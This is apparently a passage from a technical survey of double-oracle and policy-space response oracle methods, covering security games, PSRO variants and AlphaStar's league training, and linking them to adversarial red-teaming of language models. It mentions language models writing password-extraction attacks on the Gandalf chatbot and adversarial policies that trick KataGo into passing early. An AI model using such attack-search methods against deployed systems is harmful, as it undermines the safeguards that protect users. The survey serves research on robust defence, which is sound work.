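SNARES also starts with better lists. It finds the smallest set of roads that cuts off the most valuable target, draws checkpoint allocations from that set, and adds the attacker's shortest route around each allocation. This change alone reduced the time from 330 seconds to 77. Starting from random allocations raised it to 435 seconds, because useless entries slow every later step.

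On the southern Mumbai map with four checkpoints, SNARES took 31 seconds, over 1,100 times less than RUGGED. The comparison reuses the RUGGED times from 2011, so a newer computer may account for some of the difference. SNARES could also solve the whole city, with 9,503 junctions and 20,416 roads. These are its average times in seconds:

| Checkpoints | 4 targets | 8 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 27 |
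| 5 | 1,209 | 7,289 |
| 10 | 27 | 130 |
| 15 | 13 | 101 |

Solving the game with five checkpoints took far longer than with one or fifteen, so the size of the map alone does not explain the solution times. This is plausibly because the defender has little to decide with one checkpoint and can close off most of the important routes with fifteen.

### Structure matters more than size

In the Mumbai game, the defender can put checkpoints anywhere at once. *Layered Graph Security Games* (Černý, Ling and colleagues, 2024) lets both sides move through the same streets over time. It copies the map once for each time step, and every road leads from one copy to the next, so a patrol and an attack are both paths through these layers.

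If the attacker pays a fine at every encounter, the penalties add up and an ordinary linear program finds an equilibrium quickly, without double oracle. If the first encounter ends the attack, both best-response problems are NP-hard again. How the attacker pairs choices also matters here. Suppose an attacker passes two forks while the defender guards either both upper branches or both lower ones. The attacker does best to go up twice or down twice, with equal probability, and gets through half the time. Tossing a fresh coin at each fork gives every branch the same probability, but the attacker then gets through only a quarter of the time, because every route that mixes up and down meets the defender. An attack policy trained by trial and error would therefore need its earlier turns as input, since a policy based only on its current position could not play the equilibrium.

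Černý and colleagues tested double oracle on maps that included Lower Manhattan, a state park and the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut. The equilibria used a tiny fraction of the available paths, and in the main comparisons the final lists were only about two to five times as long as the equilibrium supports. Stopping each best-response search after one second made the Manhattan runs up to about three times as fast and hardly changed the length of the lists. Because a shortened search could wrongly indicate convergence, they solved the oracles exactly every 20 rounds and did not accept convergence based on a shortened search alone.

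Some larger games were easier to solve. In the state park, giving poachers one more time step let them reach a habitat rich in animals. They then went there almost every time, and the running time fell. Games in which an intruder gained by staying longer required more unpredictable play and larger supports, and took much longer to solve.

*GUARD* (Krever, Černý and colleagues, 2025) builds a benchmark from public data to test whether realistic games differ from random ones. One set of games uses recorded elephant movements in a park in Cameroon, and another uses hospitals, power stations and other infrastructure in Manhattan's Chinatown. In the zero-sum elephant games, the equilibrium supports were roughly 40 to 70 per cent as large as in games with random payoffs in the same range. Double oracle usually converged faster and more smoothly on the realistic games, so tests on random games probably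 understate how well it would work in practice.

That result does not hold in every security game. When the two sides valued targets differently and the defender committed first, the realistic games had larger supports, with 9 strategies versus about 2 in the elephant setting and 14 versus fewer than 2 in Chinatown. GUARD is also limited to short games because it lists the defender's patrol paths, and the number of paths grows rapidly with the length of the game.

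### Choosing which intrusion alerts to investigate

Exact optimisation works well on a road map, but computer networks change from minute to minute, so a strategy has to specify what to do in each situation. In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) studied the analysts who sort through alerts from an intrusion-detection system. Most alerts are false, and there are far too many to check.

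In each period of the game, ordinary users set off false alerts at random. The attacker sees these and launches attacks within a budget, which set off more alerts. The defender sees only how many alerts of each type are waiting and investigates as many as the analysts have time for. Investigating any alert from an attack exposes the attack, and the defender loses a fixed amount for each undetected attack. The attacker knows the defender's mixed strategy but not the pure strategy currently drawn from it.

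A pure strategy here is a policy, a rule that maps what a player can observe to an action. Since there are infinitely many policies, Tong and colleagues replaced both exact oracles with reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves its policy by trial and error. The rest of the loop stays the same. Each side starts with one policy that spreads its budget evenly. Each new policy trains against opponents drawn from the other side's mixture, one at the start of each training episode.

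To keep training manageable, the defender's network outputs the share of the budget for each alert type, and the attacker's network outputs a probability for each attack. With infinitely many policies, the loop may never end, but in the experiments it usually stopped in fewer than 15 rounds.

The first test used Suricata, an open-source detection system, with seven kinds of attack and seven types of alert. To imitate a large network, Tong and colleagues multiplied the rate of false alerts in their data by 100, which gave about 92,000 every half hour. In one setting the defender could investigate 1,000 of them. The learned mixture did about 50 per cent better than an even split of the budget. The even split did much better than Suricata's own fixed priorities, because an attacker who knows the order can choose attacks whose alerts rank too low to be investigated. Misjudging the attacker's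 budget worsened the result by only about 5 per cent.

In a second test, on credit-card fraud, the learned mixture's losses were typically at least 25 per cent lower than those of the alternatives, which included two earlier game-theoretic methods that plan for a single period. One of these, RIO, did 8 to 13 per cent better than the mixture against a naive attacker who greedily picked the most damaging attacks, because the mixture guards against the worst case. But a careful attacker could make RIO's result nearly 18 per cent worse.

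These results show that a randomised, adaptive policy beats fixed rules. They are weaker evidence about double oracle itself, because no baseline used the same learning method against only the latest attacker. Tong and colleagues also measured the worst case with the same learning algorithm they used as their attack oracle, so a better attacker might have done more damage.

### Larger networks and learned policies

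Later cyber-defence work has mostly tried to make the learned oracles scale. A network defender may be able to act on any subset of the devices at each step, and each added device doubles the number of subsets. *CyGym* (2025) keeps the double-oracle loop but builds each action piece by piece, using a learned estimate of its value to decide which candidates to keep.

This still became slow on large networks. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) added a filter that scores the devices and lets the search act on only the most promising. The number of devices kept grows with the logarithm of the network's size, so a network of 20,000 devices needs less than twice as many as one of 1,000. The paper reports higher payoffs than existing methods on large networks. At 20,000 devices, some competing methods ran out of memory.

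The filter may discard a device that the true best response would use. Lanier and Vorobeychik prove that if the resulting loss is at most *ε* in any situation, the total loss is at most *ε*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the present one. With *γ* = 0.95, the bound is 20*ε*. The proof does not account for learning errors, and *ε* depends on the true optimal values, which nobody can compute for a network of this size.

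Researchers have used similar methods outside computer networks. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) pits policies that feed false data to vehicle-routing systems against policies that detect it. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) uses a generative model of the adversary's behaviour in conservation areas and proves that the double-oracle loop very probably ends close to an equilibrium. Its implementation caps the number of rounds to save time, so a run can end before the guarantee applies.

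### What language-model developers lack

The defender in the Mumbai game does not list all the attacker's options, but the map determines them and an exact oracle searches them all, so if the oracle finds no better path, none exists. Tong and colleagues' method lacks that guarantee, though their defender still faced seven known kinds of attack. A language-model developer has neither a complete list of attacks nor an exact way to search them.

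Payoffs are also easier to establish in security games. Target values are estimates, and Tong and colleagues took theirs from a standard severity score for software flaws. But once the values are fixed, anyone can check whether a path crosses a checkpoint. With a language model, each entry in the payoff table is a success rate estimated from sampled answers that a fallible judge has labeled harmful or harmless.

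A security defender can easily act on a mixed strategy. The police can draw new checkpoint locations every morning, and analysts can draw a new policy every half hour. A developer who wanted to mix over trained defender models would have to keep several in service and pick one at random for each attempt. An attacker at a checkpoint also has more to lose, since a failed attack usually means arrest, while a chatbot user whose prompt fails can often try another.

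## Policy-space response oracles

Tong and colleagues' alert policies were one instance of policy-space response oracles (PSRO). *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gave this general method its name and general form. PSRO keeps the double-oracle loop, but its strategies are neural networks and its oracles are reinforcement-learning runs.

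This weakens the loop's guarantees. As with Tong and colleagues' policies, the loop may never run out of new strategies. Training returns a policy that does well, but we can't tell how far it falls short of the best one. The payoff between two networks also has to be estimated, by playing them against each other many times and averaging the results.

Reinforcement learning works as an oracle because the opponents stay fixed while a new policy trains. They are part of the learner's environment, as in a single-player game, so any standard algorithm can train the policy. If the opponents were learning too, the environment would keep changing during training.

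### One round with trained policies

For an attacker and a defender, the loop looks like this:

```
A = [random attacker]      x = [1]
D = [random defender]      y = [1]
M[1][1] = average payoff of A[1] against D[1] over N episodes

repeat:
    a = train a new attacker; in each episode,
        draw its opponent from D with probabilities y
    d = train a new defender; in each episode,
        draw its opponent from A with probabilities x
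    add a to A and d to D
    for every pair (i, j) with no entry in M:
        M[i][j] = average payoff of A[i] against D[j] over N episodes
    x, y = equilibrium of the game with payoff table M
until the budget runs out or neither a nor d beat the old mixture

return A, x, D, y
```

The learner does not observe which opponent it has drawn, but the opponent stays the same for the whole episode, so a policy with some memory can identify the opponent and adapt to it.

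The meta-solver, the line that computes *x* and *y*, sets how often each stored policy serves as a training opponent. PSRO is double oracle when the meta-solver computes an equilibrium, but other meta-solvers turn the same loop into fictitious play or training against only the latest opponent.

Lanctot and colleagues tested whether training against a mixture makes policies less dependent on particular opponents. In a game of laser tag, they trained pairs of agents together, then matched agents from separate runs that differed only in their random seed. The pairs' combined score fell by 34.2 per cent on one map and by 71.7 per cent on another where agents could see less. When they trained the agents with a parallel version of PSRO, the score fell by 5.5 and 15.0 per cent.

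The last policy from each PSRO run, used without the rest of the mixture, lost more than the mixture on two of the three maps but less on the hardest one, where it lost 11.8 per cent. A single policy trained against a varied population can evidently get much of the benefit without mixing when it is used. However, the test measured scores against unfamiliar agents, not against an opponent trained to find weaknesses.

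### The cost of the payoff table

With *n* policies on each side, the table has *n*² entries, and adding one more policy to each side requires 2*n* + 1 new matchups. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on small poker games in which training 100 policies for 10,000 episodes each took 1 million episodes. Filling the table with 1,000 episodes per matchup took another 10 million, ten times as many as training. In games that take longer to learn, training requires more computation than filling the table.

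The payoff table grows much faster with more players, because *p* players with *K* policies each produce *K*ᵖ entries. A three-player game with 100 policies per player would need a million matchups.

### Where errors come from

An approximate oracle may return a weak response, which wastes a round but does not necessarily stop progress. *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), reports that PSRO still reaches an equilibrium of a finite game if the oracle always has some chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists. As with any inexact oracle, it is hard to know when to stop. The survey cites the term "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium for a result that the available training could not improve on.

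**Noisy payoffs.** Suppose every entry in the estimated table is within *δ* of the true attack success rate, and the equilibrium of the estimated table has value *v*. Then no listed attack has a true success rate above *v* + *δ* against the defender's equilibrium mixture, and no listed defender reduces the true success rate of the attacker's equilibrium mixture below *v* − *δ*. The two sides could therefore gain at most 2*δ* in total by switching to other listed strategies.

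With 1,000 episodes, an estimated success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Among 10,000 such entries, the largest error will typically be around 6 points, which puts the worst case at about 12. Errors partly cancel when a mixture spreads over many policies. But the solver tends to give more weight to attacks that did well by chance in their test episodes, so fresh episodes give a fairer estimate of how the final mixture performs.

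**Early stopping.** Bighashdel and colleagues describe two common stopping rules, which end the run after a fixed number of rounds or when the estimated gain falls below a threshold. As in double oracle, either rule can stop the run too soon. Running more episodes per matchup would not prevent this, because it only makes the payoff table more accurate for the policies already found.

### Why a learned attacker gives only a lower bound

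Exploitability is *u* − *l*, the best possible attacker's success rate minus the rate that the best possible defender concedes. Suppose training produces an attacker that succeeds at rate *û* and a defender that holds the attacker's mixture to *l̂*. The trained attacker is one of the possible attackers, so *û* ≤ *u*. For the same reason, *l̂* ≥ *l*. Subtracting gives

*û* − *l̂* ≤ *u* − *l*.

The estimate falls short by (*u* − *û*) + (*l̂* − *l*), the sum of the two training runs' errors. Calculating this sum would require the true best responses, which are not available.

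In round 3 of the attacker-defender example, the exploitability was 60 − 30 = 30, all of it due to A3. If the attacker's training run had found a weaker version of A3 that succeeded 45 per cent of the time, the estimate would have been 15.

The inequality holds for true average payoffs, but an estimate from a limited number of test episodes can be too high by chance, especially if someone trains several attackers and reports the best score. Comparisons between defenders can also mislead, because the defender with the lower estimate may be more robust or may just be harder for that particular algorithm to learn against.

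### Training several policies at once

PSRO is slow partly because it trains each policy only after finishing the one before it. Lanctot and colleagues' parallel version fixes the number of policies in advance and trains them all at the same time, each against those below it. But the lower policies keep changing, which disturbs every policy above them.

*Pipeline PSRO* (McAleer, Fox and colleagues, 2020) trains several policies at once and freezes them from the bottom up. The lowest policy still in training faces only frozen opponents. Once it stops improving, the method freezes it and starts a new policy at the top. The policies in between get a head start by practising against opponents that are still in training. Because every policy finishes its training against a fixed mixture of opponents, the method keeps double oracle's convergence guarantee when the responses are exact.

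They tested it on Leduc poker, a game with six cards and two rounds of betting that researchers often use as a benchmark. With three policies training at once, the pipeline reached an exploitability of 0.4 almost twice as soon as a simpler scheme in which all the learners trained against the same mixture. (The paper halves the total gain, so this is 0.8 on the scale used here.)

McAleer and colleagues also applied their method to Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and about 10⁵⁰ possible lines of play. After 820,000 episodes, it won 71 per cent of its games on average against existing programs, which could not beat even intermediate human players. Exact exploitability is infeasible to compute in a game this large, so they tracked how well each new response did against the mixture. This performance fell over time, which could mean that the mixture was improving or that the learner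 was having more trouble training against it.

### Mixing at every decision

PSRO draws one policy at the start of a game and keeps it to the end, which can require a very large population. *XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two games of rock-paper-scissors. Player 1 chooses which one to play, and player 2 sees the choice. A pure strategy for player 2 specifies a move for each game, such as rock in the first and paper in the second, so player 2 has nine pure strategies. With *k* games there would be 3ᵏ.

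Player 2 needs only three of the nine strategies, since an even mixture of always rock, always paper and always scissors is unpredictable in both games. But PSRO with exact responses added all nine in 122 of 150 trials.

XDO, short for extensive-form double oracle, mixes policies at each decision instead. Its restricted game allows any move that some stored policy would make in the current situation. If the population holds "always rock" and "always paper", player 2 can also play rock in one game and paper in the other, without training a new policy. The number of rounds XDO needs grows at most linearly with the number of situations a player can face, whereas the upper bound for PSRO grows exponentially.

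In Leduc poker with exact responses, XDO reduced exploitability to 0.1 in less than a twentieth of the rounds PSRO needed. PSRO was still more exploitable after 150 rounds than XDO was after seven. This is consistent with an earlier result from Lanctot and colleagues in the same game. PSRO at first improved faster than neural fictitious self-play, which trains one network to imitate the average of all its past responses, but PSRO ended up more exploitable. They suggested that the averaged network was better at mixing late in a hand.

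XDO needs fewer rounds, but each requires solving a larger restricted game. When McAleer and colleagues replaced the exact calculations with neural networks, the advantage over PSRO shrank because solving the restricted game used much of the training experience. Tang and colleagues found that XDO's sample requirements could grow exponentially. In one of their test games, after visiting over a million decision situations, XDO was still clearly more exploitable than their version with regular response searches.

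### Getting more from each round

Anytime double oracle keeps exploitability from rising between rounds, but it needs exact solutions that are impractical in large games. McAleer and colleagues therefore also built a learned version, anytime PSRO. While an opponent network trains against the current mixture, a no-regret rule shifts the mixture's weights towards the policies that do best against that opponent. Because the opponent is only an approximate best response, exploitability can rise. In their experiments, which included Leduc poker and random games, it tended not to, and anytime PSRO did better than ordinary PSRO every time.

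Bighashdel and colleagues report an objection to the usual argument for anytime PSRO, which is that its exploitability falls steadily. Adding policies can never make the best available mixture more exploitable, whichever rule chose the training opponents. A developer could therefore run ordinary PSRO and look for the least exploitable mixture only at the end. Anytime PSRO is worth using only if its training opponents lead to better new policies, and steadily falling exploitability does not show that they do.

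*Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) changes the kind of policy added to the population. Ordinary PSRO adds deterministic policies, which always act the same way in the same situation. In a six-move version of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibrium uses all the moves equally, ordinary PSRO has to add a separate policy for each move. A single policy that randomises equally over all six would solve the game at once.

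Finding such a policy is as hard as solving the game, but a rough approximation helps. Self-play PSRO trains an extra policy against the opponent's current best response. It then adds the average of that policy over training to the population, alongside the usual response. In Leduc poker, this gave lower exploitability than PSRO and anytime PSRO from the first round. The extra policy learns from games that the other policies play anyway, so the method needs more computation but no more games.

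Zhou and colleagues' Efficient PSRO removes the payoff table. Like anytime PSRO, it uses a one-sided game, in which the learner can play any policy but the opponent can only change the weights on its stored policies. The learner's training games already show how well each stored policy does against it, so a no-regret rule can set the weights from those results without separate matchups.

On two small poker games, this approach reached similar exploitability with less than a tenth of the episodes and about a fiftieth of the running time. Most of the saving in episodes comes from skipping the table, which alone would cut the count from 11 million to 1 million. Parallel training also contributed to the larger saving in time.

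### Comparison with plain policy gradients

The simplest alternative is to train two policies against each other's current version, without a population. Policy-gradient methods train each policy by repeatedly adjusting its network's weights so that actions with good results become more likely. Training only against the current opponent can produce cycles, and avoiding them was a main reason for building methods such as PSRO.

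Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, argue that well-tuned policy gradients work at least as well. They start from a method called magnetic mirror descent, which chooses each new policy *π* to maximise

E[*q*(*A*)] − *α* KL(*π*, *ρ*) − (1/*η*) KL(*π*, *π*ₜ).

Here *q*(*A*) is the expected reward of action *A*, and KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The second term pulls the policy towards a reference *ρ*, which is usually uniform over all actions. The third keeps it close to the current policy *π*ₜ. The constant *α* controls the strength of the pull, and *η* controls the size of the step.

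The pull towards randomness stops a policy from committing fully to whatever beats the current opponent, which dampens the cycle. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves that one policy-gradient method with such a pull approaches an equilibrium in self-play. The guarantee covers the best policy found during the run, which may not be the last, and the equilibrium is that of a slightly altered game that gives players a bonus for acting randomly.

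Standard algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) have terms with much the same effect. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that earlier papers had found PPO weak because its bonus for randomness was set too low. To test this, they wrote programs that calculate exact exploitability in five games with millions of decision situations: Liar's Dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe or Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. The exact calculation avoids the lower-bound problem.

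The study compared seven algorithms in 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each. For each algorithm and game, it ran 50 combinations of settings three times each, then ran the best five combinations ten more times. The three standard policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and were about equal to one another. PSRO did poorly in three of the games and in direct play against the policy-gradient methods. In one version of Hex, several of PSRO's settings reached an exact equilibrium in some runs but not in others.

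This is strong evidence against the idea that a game with cycles requires a population, but weaker evidence about PSRO's later variants. Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original 2017 version, and many of the variants were designed to fix its slowness. Four of the five games were similar, and preliminary tests suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving beyond 10 million steps. The policy-gradient methods also started from a randomness setting that had already worked well in this kind of game. Rudolph and colleagues point out most of these limits and do not claim to have settled the question. But much of the evidence for the variants comes from games as small as Leduc poker, which has 9,457 states in the version used to test self-play PSRO. That evidence does not show that the variants would beat a well-tuned PPO in larger games.

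Policy gradients also produce a single network that randomises its own actions, so a developer does not have to keep a whole population in service. PSRO, however, trains a new opponent against its mixture in every round, which gives a running lower bound on exploitability. With policy gradients, a developer has to train such an opponent separately. Rudolph and colleagues list language-model red-teaming among the applications where simpler methods might replace game-theoretic ones.

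### Language models inside the loop

Several projects from 2026 use language models for part of this method. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses one as the oracle, which writes each new policy as a computer program. People can read such a program, which is hardly possible with a neural network's weights. As with any learned oracle, exploitability measured with this oracle is only a lower bound on the true exploitability.

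*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to design meta-solvers. It tests the designs with exact best responses, so that lucky or unlucky training runs don't affect the comparison. A design that does well in these tests may therefore do less well with the approximate responses of a large game.

Bighashdel and colleagues note that PSRO usually uses the same meta-solver to choose training opponents and to measure exploitability, which can mislead. A meta-solver may build a good population but score badly because it weights the policies poorly during evaluation. The researchers recommend judging every population by its least exploitable mixture, whichever meta-solver was used to train it.

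*Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) applies PSRO to a search in which language models develop heuristics, or practical problem-solving rules. It mentions the common shortcut of drawing one strategy from the mixture and using it for evaluation throughout the round. This saves computation but can miss the best response to the full mixture. In round 3 of the attacker-defender example, the defender mixes D1 and D2. If the single draw is D1, the best attack against it is A2, which is already on the list, so the search misses A3.

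## Choosing which opponents to train against

PSRO reproduces several older methods, depending on how its meta-solver weights the stored opponents. Putting all the weight on the newest opponent gives iterated best response, the rule behind the cycle from D1 to D3 and back. Equal weight on every past opponent gives fictitious play, which dates from 1951, and equilibrium weights give double oracle.

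The three rules have different guarantees in two-player zero-sum games. Iterated best response has no general guarantee, and it cycles forever on the attacker-defender table. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play converges in finite games. If each side keeps responding to the other's average past play, the exploitability of those averages goes to zero. Each side's latest choice may never settle, so the average is the strategy to deploy. Harold Shapiro proved a general but weak bound on the speed in 1958. With *m* attacks and *n* defenders, the error after *t* rounds is at most proportional to *t* to the power −1/(*m* + *n* − 2). For three attacks and four defenders the power is −1/5, so halving the bound takes 32 times as many rounds. Double oracle with exact responses reaches an exact equilibrium in finitely many rounds, though it can take many, as in the bigger-number game.

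### What each rule would train next

Suppose the developer has discovered attacks A1, A2 and A3, in that order. Each rule assigns weights to the three attacks, and the next defender is the one with the lowest weighted average attack success rate.

| Rule | Weights on A1, A2, A3 | Average against D1, D2, D3, D4 (%) | Next defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 0, 0, 1 | 40, 70, 10, 35 | D3 |
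| Equal weights | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 40, 40, 40, 35 | D4 |
| Equilibrium, with D1 and D2 listed | 0, ⅓, ⅔ | 50, 50, 20, 35 | D3 |
| Equilibrium, with D1, D2 and D3 listed | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 40, 40, 40, 35 | D4 |

With equal weights, the best response is the generalist, D4. Equilibrium weights take one round longer to reach D4 because they depend on which defenders are already on the list. When the list has only D1 and D2, A1 is a poor attack and gets no weight, so the best response is D3, which is very vulnerable to A1.

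Bighashdel and colleagues describe this problem as overfitting to the equilibrium of the restricted game. Some meta-solvers counter it by giving every stored strategy a minimum probability. Others mix the equilibrium with a uniform distribution over the stored strategies, or stop the equilibrium calculation early. In the example, D4 becomes the best response only if the uniform distribution makes up more than three-quarters of the mix.

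Another weakness of equal weights is that they give duplicated opponents extra weight. If the developer's collection holds A3 twice, A3 gets half the weight. D3 then averages 32.5 per cent against D4's 35, and the developer trains a specialist again. Under equilibrium weights, the two copies would share the weight that one had before. Balduzzi and colleagues make the same point with a rock-paper-scissors table that lists scissors twice. The duplicate makes the table bigger but doesn't change the set of results that mixtures can achieve.

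### Ladders and cycles

The rule for choosing opponents matters more when more of the game is cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues define a purely transitive game as one in which each agent *v* has a rating *f*(*v*), and its result against *w* is *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*). Training against any fixed opponent works in such a game, because an agent can only do better by raising its rating.

Win rates cannot exceed 1, so a more realistic ladder is the Elo rating system used in chess, where the probability of winning is an S-shaped function of the rating difference. Against a much weaker opponent, this probability is close to 1 and hardly changes as the agent improves, so a gradient-based learner gets almost no training signal. The newest opponent is the most useful to train against because it is about as strong as the learner. In a purely cyclic game, however, beating the newest opponent brings no overall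 gain.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared the rules on two strongly cyclic games. One was Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides ten coins among three areas and wins an area by placing more coins there. With the same number of oracle calls, equal weights and equilibrium weights did about equally well, and self-play did worst when only its last agent was used. When they kept all the self-play agents as a population, self-play slightly outperformed both other rules in Blotto but still came last in the second game. In Blotto, much of the benefit came from keeping the old agents, regardless of which opponents they had trained against.

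*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that the strategies in games people enjoy form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents the amount of cycling among strategies of that strength. The shape is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle because there are few ways to play perfectly and few ways to lose to everyone.

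"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that cycles among strategies of intermediate skill can be extremely long. If each player can send *n* bits of information through its moves while both a win and a loss are still possible, the game contains a cycle of at least 2ⁿ strategies. The strategies identify each other through a code in their early moves, then play to the result that a table prescribes for that pair. The table can prescribe any set of results, including a cycle. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for any table of 47 strategies, and Go allows at least 1,000 bits. Nobody would play such strategies on purpose, but a learning algorithm might move among similar ones.

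To measure the width, Czarnecki and colleagues compute an equilibrium over all the strategies and put those with positive probability in the first cluster. They remove that cluster and repeat until no strategies remain. A large cluster means a lot of cycling at that level. They sampled about 1,000 agents per game, mostly search programs of varying depth, and found that the clusters in real games were largest at middling strength. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same pattern in records of human games, with the most cycling at Elo ratings of about 1300 to 1700, and *JiangJun* (2023) found it in over 10,000 games of Chinese chess.

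Czarnecki and colleagues prove that if a population contains an entire cluster, any strategy that beats every member belongs to a better cluster. This isn't guaranteed if the population covers only part of the cluster. In a simple simulation, they repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a population with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. In all the real games, small populations cycled, but above a critical size nearly all runs reached the best strategies. A population of one was enough in a pure Elo ladder, while no size was enough in a purely cyclic game.

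If this picture is right, a program that starts near the top needs few stored opponents, and the newest one may be enough. This would help explain why self-play works so well in Go. But the guarantee holds only between whole clusters, so a strong strategy can still lose to an individual strategy from a much weaker cluster.

### Rewarding variety

If a population has to cover many styles of play, rewarding new members for being different seems natural, but it is hard to define "different" in a way that helps.

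Balduzzi and colleagues' measure, effective diversity, counts only agents that have positive probability in the population's equilibrium. With equilibrium probabilities *p* and results *φ*, it is

*d* = Σᵢ Σⱼ *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ max(*φ*(*i*, *j*), 0),

the average margin by which these agents beat one another. For rock, paper and scissors, with a win worth 1, it is 3 × 1/9 = 1/3. If one agent beats all the others, it is zero.

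They turned this measure into a training rule called rectified Nash, in which each agent in the equilibrium trains only against opponents it already beats or ties with. Training agents on their weaknesses would make the population more alike. For example, rock trained to cope with paper becomes more like scissors. In both of their games, the rule beat self-play and training against opponents weighted equally or by the equilibrium. They acknowledge the danger that, in a game where every agent has some flaw that no other agent shares, the population will fill up with specialists, each good at exploiting one opponent.

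Other methods add a bonus for diversity to the best-response objective. In *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021), the new policy maximises

expected reward + *λ*₁ × behavioural diversity + *λ*₂ × response diversity.

Behavioural diversity measures how far the situations a new policy reaches and the actions it takes differ from those of the existing population. Response diversity measures how far its payoffs lie from anything a mixture of existing policies could produce. If the constants weighting these two bonuses are both zero, the result is an ordinary best response. The argument for the bonuses is that a population without variety may get stuck in a local cycle that is easy to exploit (*Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, 2021).

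A defender can have unusual payoffs and still be weak. Suppose every attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time against a defender D5. Against the closest mixture of D1, D2 and D3, each attack succeeds 40 per cent of the time. The straight-line distance from that mixture, calculated over the three success rates, is 8.7 points for D4 and 86.6 points for D5, so the useless defender counts as about ten times as "diverse" as the useful one. If the objective is minus the average attack success rate plus *λ* times this distance, D5 scores higher than D4 once *λ* exceeds about 0.7. Effective diversity avoids this particular mistake, because D5 would never have positive probability in an equilibrium.

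Bighashdel and colleagues report a more general objection from Yao and colleagues (2023), that widening the range of payoffs does not necessarily bring a population closer to an equilibrium. Yao and colleagues propose instead to enlarge the set of policies that mixtures of the population can imitate. Enlarging this set cannot raise the exploitability of the best available mixture and may lower it.

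*Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) gives a small example of the trade-off, using language models to write attacks on Gandalf, a game in which a chatbot guards a password. A search for improvement found good attacks but explored little. A search for novelty explored widely, but its attacks were worse on average. Both collected enough attacks to beat the first six levels.

### The AlphaStar league

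The best-known large training population was used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the real-time strategy game StarCraft II. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) presents it as the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport without restrictions on the game. The paper *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaStar was rated above 99.8 per cent of officially ranked players.

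StarCraft players choose one of three races with different units. The league had three main agents, one per race, and nine exploiters whose job was to find weaknesses. It also kept frozen copies of past players. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* describes who trained against whom:

- Main agents played against one another and against the frozen players. They were the agents DeepMind meant to use.
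- Main exploiters, one per race, played only against the main agents. After reaching a high win rate or a time limit, each left a frozen copy in the league and started again.
- League exploiters, two per race, played against all the frozen players to find weaknesses the whole league shared. They also left copies behind and sometimes started again.

A main exploiter is close to a best-response oracle for the attacker, but it responds to the current main agents and not to an equilibrium mixture. Restarting the exploiter matters because it might otherwise turn into another good all-round player.

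The league used prioritised fictitious self-play, which gives more weight to opponents that often beat the learner. In the running example, A1, A2 and A3 beat D3 in 70, 40 and 10 per cent of attempts, so weights proportional to those rates are 7/12, 4/12 and 1/12. Under these weights, D1 and D2 would each lose 32.5 per cent of the time on average, slightly less than D4's 35 per cent, so a developer who kept the weights fixed would train another specialist. But the weights change during training. Once the defender is D4, all three attacks succeed equally often and get equal weight, and D4 is the best response to equal weights. Training that reaches D4 therefore stays there, which is not true of any specialist. Whether training reaches D4 depends on how gradually the defender and the weights change.

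This rule needs no payoff table or equilibrium computation. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) applied league training to simulated football. It describes the main agent's goal as beating everyone in the population, whereas PSRO would concentrate on a subset chosen by game-theoretic analysis.

Ablation experiments, which remove parts of the system to see what they contribute, showed why rating alone is a poor guide. Plain self-play reached almost as high a rating as self-play combined with prioritised opponents, but it led to more forgetting, with a lower worst-case win rate against past versions. Adding the exploiters made the main agents stronger still.

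AlphaStar's success came from human data as well as from the league. The agents first learned to imitate human games, and a penalty kept them close to human play during reinforcement learning. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that a start like this puts a program high up the spinning top, where there is less cycling. Training three kinds of agent also took much more computation. AlphaStar's rating against human players is an average over opponents who mostly were not looking for flaws in it specifically.

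### Attackers that beat superhuman Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo, a superhuman open-source Go program that learned by self-play. The attackers could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. KataGo searches ahead before each move, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

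The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of KataGo's compute. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

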